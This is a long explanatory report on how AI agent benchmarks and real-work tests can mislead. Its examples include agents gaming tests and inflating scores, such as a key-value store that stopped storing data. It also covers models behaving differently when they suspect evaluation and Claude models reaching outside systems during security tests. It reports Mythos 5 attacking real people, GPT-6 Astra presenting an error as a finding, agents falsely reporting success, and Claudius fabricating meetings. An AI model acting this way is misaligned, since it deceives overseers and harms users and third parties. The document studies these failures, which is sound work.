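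Deliberate cheating contributed very little to the scores. In 38 of 2,912 runs (1.3%), reviewers found that the agent had tried to get the score without doing the engineering. Only eight of those runs would have earned any points, and Cole and colleagues set all eight scores to zero.

The visible cases were still useful for choosing between attempts. Picking the attempt with the best visible score out of eight raised the hidden score by 6.4 points over picking at random, about half the gain from always picking the attempt with the best hidden score. A shop that tests two refund agents on last year's messages would probably pick the better one, but would overestimate how well it would handle new messages.

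Telling the agent to check more carefully didn't help. Cole and colleagues took finished solutions to two of the tasks and had fresh runs of the same models work on them for another hour. They told half of the runs to test every change on the visible cases and keep the original if nothing was better. These runs left the solution unchanged more often (18% versus 3%), but their hidden scores were no higher. Across both groups, 92 runs made the solution worse, and in 80 of these the visible score stayed the same or rose. The agents needed new test cases more than further checks on the visible ones.

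The 18-point figure does not predict results on ordinary work, because the benchmark overrepresents tasks that agents find hard. Mercor rejected any task on which a leading agent already averaged two-thirds of the way to the ceiling. Hidden cases can also be harder for anyone. On a task about concrete buildings, Cole and colleagues allowed for this by comparing the agents' gap with that of the best-known designs. The agents' gap was larger, but about half of the excess was related to the size of the buildings in the hidden set.

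### Missing requirements and unrealistic tests

An agent can also earn a high score without doing the work. In *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems*, Liu, Krentsel and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write *key-value stores*, simple databases that save a value under a label and return it on request. The agents worked in rounds, trying to make the store faster while still passing its correctness tests. After about 12 rounds without progress, the speed rose about sixfold. A surprised human reviewer read the code and found that the program no longer stored the values. The benchmark generated them by a predictable rule, so the program recomputed each one when it was requested. This gave the right answer every time in the test, but would have lost a real customer's data.

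*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by several of the same researchers, uses this case to separate two kinds of fault. The *requirement gap* is the difference between what people want and the requirements they have written down. Nobody had written that a store must keep whatever values its users give it, because no human engineer would need to be told. The *model gap* is the difference between the conditions a test assumes and the conditions in real use, where "model" means a picture of the environment, not a language model. The test assumed predictable values, but real customers' data isn't predictable.

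Fixing one gap doesn't fix the other. With realistic test values, a program that recomputed the values instead of storing them would fail, but the requirement would still be missing. Writing down the requirement alone wouldn't make the test distinguish between a program that stored the values and one that recomputed them. Liu and colleagues recommend random values that a program can't reconstruct, and tests such as restarting the store and checking that the data is still there.

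Krentsel and colleagues also distinguish an *evaluation gap*, where a grader accepts work that breaks the written requirements under the conditions it is supposed to cover. The thin unit tests in SWE-bench are an example. A mathematical proof can close this gap, but it can't show that the requirements are right or that the assumed conditions are realistic. People can state everything they want from a circuit that only has to add two 8-bit numbers, and they can list every possible input. They can't do this for most software, partly because they discover what they want by watching it run. In Krentsel and colleagues' example, someone realises that large refunds need human approval only after an agent has issued its first four-figure refund.

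Whether a shortcut is cheating can depend entirely on the requirements. In another of Liu and colleagues' runs, the store became much faster by assuming that all labels were closely spaced whole numbers, as they were in the test. With most real data, it would have silently returned wrong answers. But if the customer's labels were also closely spaced whole numbers, the shortcut would have been a sensible way to save time, and the right response would be to write the assumption down.

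Writing a requirement down can be enough to correct an agent. Liu and colleagues asked an agent for a store that ran within 8 GB of memory, and it produced one that used all 8 GB while idle and crashed within 30 seconds of testing. After they added a field for spare memory to the specification, the same agent left about 15% free. This is a single anecdote with no comparison group, but the structured feedback worked without retraining, and the new field can be reused for the next store.

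It is less clear how much extra AI reviewers can help. Krentsel and colleagues argue that reviewers who see the same requirements and tests can miss whatever the requirements and tests leave out. But Liu and colleagues had some success with an AI auditor that looked for suspicious shortcuts every few rounds and wrote new tests to block them. An auditor like this can apply common sense about what a database is for, but it probably can't work out a particular shop's unwritten refund rules.

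### How much a shortcut can add to a score

The key-value store was an agent's invention inside one research project. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, looked for similar problems in 2,385 traces from 15 existing benchmarks. Their standard is *protocol validity*: a score is good evidence of an ability only if an agent needs that ability to earn it. To measure how far a shortcut inflates a score, they subtract the score without the shortcut from the score with it:

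inflation = score with the shortcut − score without it

They had a suitable comparison in only five cases. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Benchmark | What earned the extra credit | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| WildClawBench | The grader gave full marks to an empty submission | 1.00 |
| EdgeBench | A loophole in the scoring software | 0.859 |
| EdgeBench | Feedback during the run gave away the target | 0.835 |
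| Test of finding cause and effect in data | The order of the data gave away the answer | 0.621 |
| Frontier Science | The agent found the answer in a published paper | 0.447 |

These five cases show that a shortcut can account for most of a score, but not how often this happens. The benchmark's makers reported the two EdgeBench results, and Shao and colleagues built the cause-and-effect test to see whether their method could explain such a failure. In that test, code that looked ordinary raised the score from 0.018 to 0.639 by using the order of the data.

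The wider audit found misleading credit in 67% of the Frontier Science traces, but that set contained only runs that had passed. In five other sets, including one of 300 coding traces, it found none. Several of the remaining sets contained only traces that people had already flagged as suspicious, so their rates can't be applied to the whole benchmark. The audit also relied on an LLM judge. On 53 Frontier Science traces that people had labelled, the judge missed 9 of the 38 runs that had copied from a source and wrongly flagged 2 that hadn't.

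A user with a scientific question might be glad that the agent had found the published answer. The high Frontier Science scores could still be good evidence that an agent searches well, but they are weak evidence that it could solve a problem with no published answer, which is the ability the benchmark was supposed to measure.

The empty submission on WildClawBench involved no shortcut by the agent. The 2025 audit of τ-bench had already found the same kind of fault in that benchmark, where an agent can pass some tasks by doing nothing but fails them if it looks up the order, talks to the customer and then makes a small mistake.

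Repeating the test doesn't expose this fault. A do-nothing agent passes the same tasks every time, so its pass^8 equals its single-try score. A better check is to run a do-nothing agent before any real one and repair every task it passes. Cole and colleagues made similar checks in OWE-Bench: that a missing submission gets the minimum score, and that the unchanged starting solution gets the expected baseline.

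### Agents that recognise a test

So far, the agents have had some information about the cases or the grader. An agent can also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 for *alignment*, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

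This doesn't mean that Mythos 5.2 behaved differently in 96% of the tests. A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it, and it can believe it and still act as usual. The figure also doesn't measure how well the model can tell tests from real work. That would require knowing how often it has the same suspicion during real work, such as when a real customer asks for a refund. If that rate were also 96%, the suspicion would be almost no help in telling the two apart.

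*Evaluation invariance*, meaning that a model behaves the same whether or not it thinks it is in a test, matters more. The evidence on this is thin. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) mainly criticises Anthropic for giving little idea of how awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction. Anthropic did report that in 43% of its automated audits of Mythos 5.2, its tools for reading the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made. The figure for three earlier models was 32% to 36%. These figures do not show whether awareness made the choices better or worse.

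*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which two Claude models attempted a task that offered a tempting way to cheat, with and without an opening line telling them it was a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line added, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a couple of days' work on one task, and the author calls it very tentative. The line may also have worked partly as an implied instruction to behave well. Either way, a team that tested Fable 5.2 only in obvious tests could underestimate how often it would cheat elsewhere. On another task, which had a flawed grader but wasn't designed as a trap, Fable 5.2 did take shortcuts.

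Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, warns that a model capable of deception could use its awareness of being tested to appear harmless, then act differently afterwards. That would undermine tests for safety more than tests for skill. Knowing that the customer is simulated doesn't help a refund agent find the right order, though the agent might try harder. But that knowledge could make the agent more careful about confirming the customer's identity, and a shop might then wrongly conclude that the agent is always this careful.

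Agents can also behave worse when they think a situation is only a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained access to outside organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious.

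In an incident at AISI, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in a simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore recommend counting bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

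Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in this kind of test, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because training had improved or because the models knew they were being tested. The two explanations imply very different behaviour in real use, and better scores on the same tests can't show which is right.

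### Tests built from real traffic

Testing agents on requests from real users is one way to narrow these gaps. These requests are more varied than invented ones and should give the agent fewer clues that it is being tested. RealSWE partly did this for coding by shortening benchmark tasks to match what users write, but its tasks and hidden tests still came from benchmarks.

Krentsel and colleagues recommend introducing agent-written software in stages. Engineers first replay recorded activity, then run a *shadow deployment*, in which the new version receives a copy of live traffic but can't affect users. They then release it to a small group, and finally to everyone, with a way to return to the old version if something goes wrong. These practices are established in software engineering, but the paper doesn't test how well they work for AI agents.

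A shop could adapt these methods for its refund agent, but conversations are harder to replay than database requests. Suppose the old agent asked a customer for a photo of the broken kettle, and the new one asks for the order number. The recorded reply contains a photo, so the replay stops making sense from that point. A shadow deployment has the same problem after the first message, because the customer is replying to the live agent rather than the one being tested. The shop could use a language model to write the rest of the customer's replies, but that reintroduces an artificial customer, which the agent might recognise.

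Real traffic also comes without correct answers to score against. Comparing the new agent's decisions with the old one's shows where they differ but not which was right, so staff still have to judge a sample. If engineers keep adjusting the agent until it handles last month's messages well, those messages become visible cases, and the score on them will probably be too high for the same reason as in OWE-Bench. Krentsel and colleagues recommend keeping some cases out of development for the final test.

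Releasing the agent to a small group of customers avoids the problem with replays, because the customers respond to the agent itself. A small release can still miss rare failures. If an agent makes a serious mistake in 1% of conversations, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of seeing none in 300 conversations is 0.99^300, or about 5%. So 300 conversations without one are reasonable evidence that the rate is below about 1%. A shop with 10,000 conversations a month could still have nearly 100 serious mistakes a month at such a rate.

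The shop can also monitor the assumptions behind its tests once the agent is in use, as Krentsel and colleagues suggest for software. For example, if every test order has a single payment method, a counter can alert staff when customers start paying with two gift cards. Staff can then add such orders to the tests, perhaps before the agent gets a refund wrong.

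## Freelance and office work judged by professional standards

A programmer can check an agent's patch by running it, but no unit test can measure whether a bathroom design is tasteful or an advertisement is persuasive. A person has to judge whether a client would pay for such work. Researchers have built several benchmarks on that kind of judgment. On one, AI agents matched or beat professionals on most tasks by early 2026, while on another they failed nearly every task.

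### The Remote Labor Index

In October 2025, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released the *Remote Labor Index*, a benchmark of 240 freelance projects. In one project, a client had an engagement ring with an emerald-cut stone and wanted to see it with a marquise-cut one, which is pointed at both ends. A freelance designer worked from a photo and a table of measurements, and delivered a 3D model of the new ring with realistic pictures of it in rose and yellow gold.

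To collect projects for *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork and paid an average of $41 for each sample of past work. They found other projects elsewhere, and excluded any project that needed a conversation with the client. Each project consists of a brief, the files the freelancer started from, and the finished work. The professionals reported spending a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5 hours per project, and the average price was $633. The researchers keep all but ten projects private to prevent contamination.

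An agent gets the brief and the files, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. They give it a 1 if a reasonable client would not accept it as the commissioned work, a 2 if the client would accept it and it satisfies the brief as well as the professional's version does, and a 3 if it is also better overall. The *automation rate* is the share of projects that get a 2 or a 3. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards.

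They report that evaluators agreed with one another more than 94% of the time. If that is a simple percentage, it is less impressive than it sounds, because nearly all the agents' work failed. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of projects would agree 0.97² + 0.03², or about 94%, of the time. It would be more useful to know how often a second evaluator agreed when the first had accepted a project.

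### From 2.5% to 15.8%

The best agent in October 2025 had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects out of 240. Claude Opus 4.6 later raised the record to 4.17%, or ten projects. On 16 June 2026, *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* (Dunham, 2026) quoted a Scale AI researcher who had worked on the benchmark as saying "we are still seeing less than 5%". Within a month, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5.

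Early reports, such as The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, gave Fable 5 a score of 16.1%. *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, explains that US export controls had interrupted the evaluation after 218 projects. A score of 16.1% on 218 projects is 35 successes. Counting the 22 missing projects as failures would have lowered the score to 14.6% (35/240). The later figure of 15.8% matches 38 successes out of 240, so the model probably finished the set and passed three of the remaining 22.

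With 240 projects, the 95% margin of error on Fable 5's rate is about 5 points either way. Its lead over the others is fairly safe, but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 are only five projects apart, so their order could be due to chance. The July results don't include GPT-6 Astra or Fable 5.2, which came later, so they may understate what the best agents can do now. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page was even further out of date in November 2026, when it still described the scores as being in the low single digits.

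Even Fable 5's better work often had obvious faults. Its ring was much better than earlier models' attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were crude and rounded. The Center for AI Safety says a client wouldn't accept the ring as finished.

### What changed besides the model

The harness improved along with the models. In the first evaluations, agents had one hour for each project and little of the relevant software (Brand and Burnham, 2026, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*). By July they had up to 24 hours, a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a powerful graphics processor when a project needed one. The Center for AI Safety ran the models in their makers' coding tools, Claude Code and Codex, and added a tool for clicking and typing in ordinary programs. It allowed each model $50 of computing per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more per word.

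The July results don't show how much of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% came from the models alone, because they don't include the older models in the new harness. More time and software were probably not enough to produce the rise, since Claude Opus 4.5 already had both when it scored about 4%. Comparing Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 is a better test of the models themselves, because both ran in Claude Code with the same additions, although Fable had three times the budget.

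The Center for AI Safety also added a *worker-critic loop*, in which one agent does the project and a second reviews the result as a demanding client would, by opening the files, taking screenshots and checking them against the brief. The worker revises until the critic accepts the result or the money runs out. The Center added the critic because workers tended to overrate their own work. It says the critic improved results but does not say by how much.

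Agents have been similarly overoptimistic about their own work on other benchmarks. The *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* from Zapier, which sells workflow automation, covers tasks that span several business applications. In one analysis of failed tasks on this benchmark, Claude Opus had reported success in 72% of its failures, GPT-5.4 in 84% and Gemini in 91%. Asking these agents whether they had finished would catch few of their failures, leaving many for a separate check to find.

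A critic's comments let an agent correct its work within a single project, without retraining or changes to its standing instructions. The loop doesn't by itself save those comments for the next project, so the agent could make the same crude prongs on every ring. Human comments have limits too. People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can't Finish Without You* describes an Upwork test on simple freelance jobs, in which agents completed between 4% and 68% of the work alone. Expert feedback raised completion but took much more time and never made the agents reliable across all the jobs.

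A low automation rate can be expensive because failed attempts also cost money. If Fable 5 spent its full $150 budget on every project and succeeded on 15.8% of them, each acceptable project would cost about $950, compared with an average of $633 for a human professional. The actual amount spent on the model must be lower, because most projects finished under the limit, but someone also has to check which projects are acceptable. Mazeika and colleagues' measure of potential savings excludes the cost of failed attempts and assumes that the buyer already knows which ones failed.

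### An AI judge that overestimated newer models

Human evaluation of these projects is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to replace it with an LLM judge, an agent built on a leading model. The agent opened the professional's work and the AI's work in real applications, inspected both, and decided whether a client would accept the AI's version.

The researchers calibrated the judge on four older systems: Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Manus 1.6 Max. People had accepted 3.3% of those systems' work overall, so they adjusted the judge's threshold until the judge accepted about the same share. They then gave it work by two models that weren't used in the calibration.

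| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the judge | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four older systems | 3.3% | about 3% | about 1× |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9× |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3× |

A judge with a fixed error rate would have been easy to correct for. To see that this one's error rate changed, let *p* be the share of projects that people accept, *s* the share of good projects that the judge accepts, and *f* the share of bad projects that it accepts. Then:

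judge's acceptance rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

For the older systems, the judge accepted about 3.3% of all projects, so it accepted at most 3.3/96.7, or 3.4%, of the bad ones. For GPT-5.5, it must have accepted at least (17.9 − 6.25)/93.75, or 12.4%, of the bad projects, even if it accepted every good one. For Opus 4.8, the minimum is 11.4%. So the judge was at least three times as likely to accept a bad project from the new models as from the older systems.

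According to the Center for AI Safety, judging this work takes the same skills as doing it. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had to model a redesigned bathroom in 3D and produce realistic pictures of it. Its 3D model was a misshapen block without textures, but the picture looked good because GPT-5.5 had made it with an image generator. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D file and look at the geometry, but an agent that can't reliably operate the software will look at the picture instead.

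The new models' failures may also be harder to spot. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, weaker models overlook relevant files or produce unusable results, while stronger ones meet the obvious requirements but miss details that a reader would find only by combining several sources. Researchers who calibrate a judge on the weaker models' failures learn little about how it will handle the stronger models' failures. The worker-critic loop could have made this worse, because if the new models revised their work until an AI critic found no more faults, the remaining faults would mostly be ones that AI reviewers miss. The published experiment doesn't test this.

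A business that monitored its agents with such a judge would overestimate their improvement. Suppose a design agency switched from one of the older systems to GPT-5.5. Its dashboard would show the success rate rising from 3.3% to 17.9%, a gain of 14.6 points. The real gain would be about 3 points, and the remaining four-fifths of the measured gain would come from the judge's mistakes. The dashboard would still show a gain if the new model's work looked better without being any more acceptable, and it could show one even if the work got worse.

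The agency could catch this with little effort by having a person check some of the work that the judge accepts. The judge's acceptance rate for GPT-5.5 works out to 43 of 240 projects, but people accepted only 15, so at least 28 of the 43 were bad. A reviewer who checked ten of the 43 at random would expect to find six or seven bad ones. The agency would need to repeat the check whenever it changed the model or harness, because the old calibration doesn't cover the new errors.

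The judge ranked the models much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. It also correctly placed both new models well above the old ones. The agency could reasonably use it to choose between two agents, but not to decide whether their work can go to clients unchecked.

### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

The Index's evaluators have to imagine what a client would accept. Epoch AI avoided this by testing agents on its own work, where staff already know what they would accept from a colleague. In the test, described by Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, six models each attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model received about as much background as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had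 one attempt at each task and no human help.

In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch staff scored AI models' work with a rubric based on what they would expect from a human employee. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting 65% of the rubric items on average. A score of 100% would have meant that Epoch could hand the task over. Staff would have rejected or revised the work on every task if a person had submitted it.

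A score of 65% therefore doesn't mean that the agents could do 65% of the job, because they may have met only the easier items. Other benchmarks show the gap between partial and complete success directly. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, another test of professional work, the leading model averages 77.4% but passes only 45.9% of tasks.

The most worrying failure came in a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra had to test other AI models. It set the limit on how much text they could produce too low, so they returned no answer in 22% of the runs. Astra then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. The finding looked interesting in the write-up, and a manager would have had to inspect the settings to discover that it was false.

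In a graphic design task, Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch's style but still produced a chart cluttered with too much information, while Epoch's designer drew a simple one. The models generally did better on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis than on work where they had to infer a standard from examples or decide what was worth doing.

The test originally included making a basic chart, but Hong and colleagues removed that task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates this step in its daily work. Removing tasks makes the average score harder to interpret over time. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that agents have mastered, the score could stay near 65% while agents take over more of the work.

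In November, Epoch tested six models again. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met Epoch's standard for an employee. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines the results of many benchmarks. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on the index, where the best score a few weeks earlier had been 169.

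Eleven tasks at one research group are a small sample, and staff might be unusually strict about work that could replace their own. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a new employee who drew a cluttered chart would get comments and redraw it. An earlier test, described in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, was a little more forgiving. Epoch researcher Anson Ho gave an agent two rounds of comments on one of the tasks, and counted a task as done if the result was good enough to want to use. The agents still failed every task. One agent got stuck on the footnotes when moving an article from Google Docs to two websites.

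### Why GDPval gives much higher scores

OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* gives a very different impression. It covers 44 occupations with a lot of digital work, drawn from the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals devised 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all, which take a person seven hours on average. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer must prepare a quote for a prospective client from a spreadsheet of prices, following World Health Organization standards. Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's and choose the better one or call it a tie.

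By February 2026, the best model on GDPval, GPT-5.2 Pro, won 60% of the comparisons and tied 14%. Its combined rate of wins and ties, the measure closest to the one used in the Remote Labor Index, was therefore 74%, while the best score on the Index at the time was about 4%. There was a similar gap for a single model, GPT-5.2, which had a combined rate of 71% on GDPval and scored 2.5% on the Index.

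Brand and Burnham compared both benchmarks with *APEX-Agents*, a third test of professional work.

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of work | Mostly research and writing | Banking, consulting and corporate law | Mostly multimedia |
| Where tasks came from | Experts devised them | Experts devised them, and made them hard for models | Real freelance projects |
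| Average human time | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Grading | Experts compare with a professional's work | An LLM judge checks a list of facts | Experts compare with a professional's work |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

The kind of work probably explains most of the difference between GDPval and the Index. GDPval's tasks usually end in a document, a spreadsheet or an email, which language models are good at producing. The Index was limited to projects that evaluators could view or hear in a web browser, so it includes a lot of animation, 3D design and audio, and leaves out work such as back-end programming. Agents doing those projects were also limited to free Linux programs, because Photoshop and some other standard design software don't run on Linux. In one of the early harnesses, agents relied on a separate AI model to make videos, so its trouble with lettering showed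 up in their work.

Task length can't fully explain the differences in scores, since the best score on APEX-Agents was far below the best on GDPval even though APEX-Agents tasks take people less than a third of the time. Its designers deliberately made the tasks harder for models, which partly accounts for the low score. They also gave the agent messy folders containing duplicate files and material about unrelated clients, whereas GDPval and the Index supply only what the task needs.

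Benchmark designers choose which kinds of work to test. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026) that GDPval was wrong to choose its fields by their share of GDP, because the best models are too expensive for much of that work. Their 206 tasks leave out government and real estate and concentrate on fields such as chip design, finance and cybersecurity. That selection is sensible for tracking the most valuable uses of leading models, but the results are of little use to someone running an estate agency.

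So the results of GDPval and the Index can both be right. GDPval is more relevant to a shop that wants an agent to write quotes for suppliers, and the Index is more relevant to one that wants product videos. Neither benchmark includes a client who changes their mind, or company rules that aren't in the brief. Brand and Burnham conclude that even very high scores would mean that agents take over carrying out tasks, while people spend more of their time planning, delegating and checking.

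About 5% of GDPval's tasks ask for a forecast or analysis as of a date that has now passed, so an agent with web access can look up what happened. OpenAI built an automatic grader for GDPval, but it agreed with human experts about 5 percentage points less often than the experts agreed with one another, and OpenAI doesn't consider it a full replacement for them.

### Task length and success

METR's time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, depends on longer tasks being harder. To estimate it, researchers fit a curve to the model's results. If *t* is the time a task takes a person and *p* is the model's chance of success, then:

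log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log(t)

The number *b* describes how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. At the horizon *h*, *p* is one half and the left side is zero, so log(h) = a/b. For example, if *a* is 0, *b* is 1 and time is in hours, the horizon is one hour, and the model would succeed on 20% of four-hour tasks.

The Center for AI Safety grouped the projects in the Index by how long the professionals had taken to complete them, and found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. If success rates are flat, *b* is zero and there is no horizon to calculate. If they rise with length, *b* is negative and the formula gives a length above which the model succeeds more than half the time, which makes no sense as a limit on what it can do.

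Professionals can transcribe a piece of music or try out a video game fairly quickly, but current agents can't do either well. Coding and digital art can take a person hours, and agents finish some of that work in minutes. Across such a mix of projects, whether an agent succeeds depends more on the kind of work than on its length. One of the longest public projects, a 3D model of some earbuds with five animations, took 60 hours because of its many small details.

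The evidence for a completely flat line is limited. Fable 5 had only about 38 successes, so if the projects were split into four equal groups, the success rate in each would have a standard error of nearly 5 points, which could hide a gentle decline. The freelancers also estimated their own hours, though their estimates fit well with what they charged. And length could still matter within one kind of work even if it doesn't across all of them. The Center for AI Safety accepts that longer coding tasks are harder for agents, so its result doesn't contradict METR's, which come largely from software. But it does mean that a manager can't assume from a horizon measured on software that an agent will manage any office job of the same length.

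### Rankings and the speed of progress

A reasonable reply to all this is that buyers mostly need to know which agent is best and whether agents are improving, and the scores are good for judging both. The AI judge ranked the models in roughly the right order, although its scores were inflated. GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch's capabilities index in October and was one of the two leaders on Epoch's office work. Brand and Burnham expect progress on these benchmarks to go along with real usefulness.

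The gap is also closing quickly. The best automation rate on the Index rose more than sixfold in about nine months. Agents are also getting better at operating ordinary software, a weakness of both the workers and the judge, so a judge built on a newer model might well have opened the bathroom file. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, compared with 65.7% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and took about half as long per task.

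But a ranking doesn't show how much checking an agent's work needs. In July, Fable 5 was clearly the best agent on the Index, and a client would still have rejected about five of every six projects it delivered. Fast progress makes it harder to plan for this checking, because any estimate of the failure rate soon goes out of date. A business that rejected agents in June because of the 5% figure had a good reason, and should have tried them again in July. It would have had to test them on its own work, as Epoch did when it found that its basic charts were ready to hand over but its pilot experiments were not.

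## A shop run by an AI agent

Epoch's tests ended when the agent handed in its work. An agent that runs a shop has to deal with the results of its earlier decisions, such as unsold stock from last week and customers who want another discount. In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put a Claude model in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. They called the experiment Project Vend.

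### How the shop worked

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, which lasted about a month. The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, decided what to stock, what to charge and how to answer customers. It was instructed to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

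The agent could search the web, change the checkout prices and talk to customers on Slack, the office messaging system. It used email to order goods and to ask for physical work such as restocking, for which Andon Labs charged by the hour. The emails did not reach anyone outside the experiment, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling the agent. The shop's full history was too long for the model to read at once, so the agent kept notes on matters such as its balance and expected cash flow.

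### Losses and a blue blazer

Claudius was good at finding suppliers. When someone asked for Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two sellers of Dutch products. It also followed an employee's suggestion to sell special items by pre-order.

Claudius was much worse at making money. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and Claudius said it would keep the request in mind. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, other people wanted metal cubes too, and the agent quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. For a time, it told customers to pay into a Venmo account it had made up.

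Customers also talked Claudius into discounts. It offered Anthropic employees 25% off, and one of them pointed out that they were 99% of its customers. A shop that takes 25% off nearly every sale has to mark its goods up by a third just to break even (1/0.75 is about 1.33). The employee's criticism was specific and correct, and Claudius agreed that it was an excellent point. It announced that it would end discount codes but was offering them again within days.

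Anthropic's chart of the shop's net value shows that the shop lost money, but Anthropic doesn't state the total loss. The steepest drop came when the agent bought a lot of metal cubes that it was going to sell for less than it had paid.

On 31 March 2025, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with Sarah from Andon Labs, but nobody of that name worked there. When a real employee pointed this out, the agent threatened to find another restocking service. It later claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff objected that a language model can't wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It then noticed that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes recorded a meeting in which security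 told it that somebody had modified it as a joke, but no such meeting took place. After giving staff this explanation, it went back to running the shop.

Anthropic doesn't know what started the episode or why it ended. It looks like drift within a long session, with the agent's invention of Sarah as the early mistake, but that is a guess. The agent's instructions also wrongly described its Slack messages as emails.

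### New tools, compulsory checks and an AI manager

By December 2025, the business had largely stopped having loss-making weeks. Anthropic's follow-up, also titled *Project Vend* (2025), describes the changes. Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5 replaced Sonnet 3.7, and neither had special training in shopkeeping. The business had also added a second machine in San Francisco and opened in New York and London.

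The agent got a customer database, reminders, and a web browser for comparing prices and delivery times. The inventory system now always showed what the agent had paid for each item. Payment links let the agent collect a customer's money before ordering something unusual. The agent still had to go through a person to buy anything.

Anthropic says one of the most helpful changes was requiring the agent, through its new prompt, to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. In the first phase, the agent tended to answer requests for new products with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. After the change, prices rose and waits grew longer, but the quotes were realistic. Anthropic compares such procedures to a company's institutional memory, and they are a simple way to learn from written lessons.

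Anthropic gives much less credit to the new manager, an agent called Seymour Cash that set sales targets and approved financial decisions. After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But Cash also tripled the number of refunds, which give up the whole price rather than part of it, and doubled the number of store credits. It turned down more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. Some nights Cash and Claudius filled their channel with messages about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic thinks the shop may have made money in spite of Cash, which ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses.

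Clothius, an agent that designed T-shirts, hats and other branded goods, was more useful. Anthropic thinks this was partly because its separate job let Claudius concentrate on food and drink. Clothius even made a profit on some tungsten cubes, and doing so became easier once Andon Labs bought a machine to engrave them.

### Was it the model or the procedures?

Project Vend can't separate the effect of better models from that of better procedures. Anthropic kept changing the harness, with no clean break between the phases, and also added products and locations. Staff customers had also begun to tire of pressing the agent for deals, which could have raised profits without any improvement in the agent.

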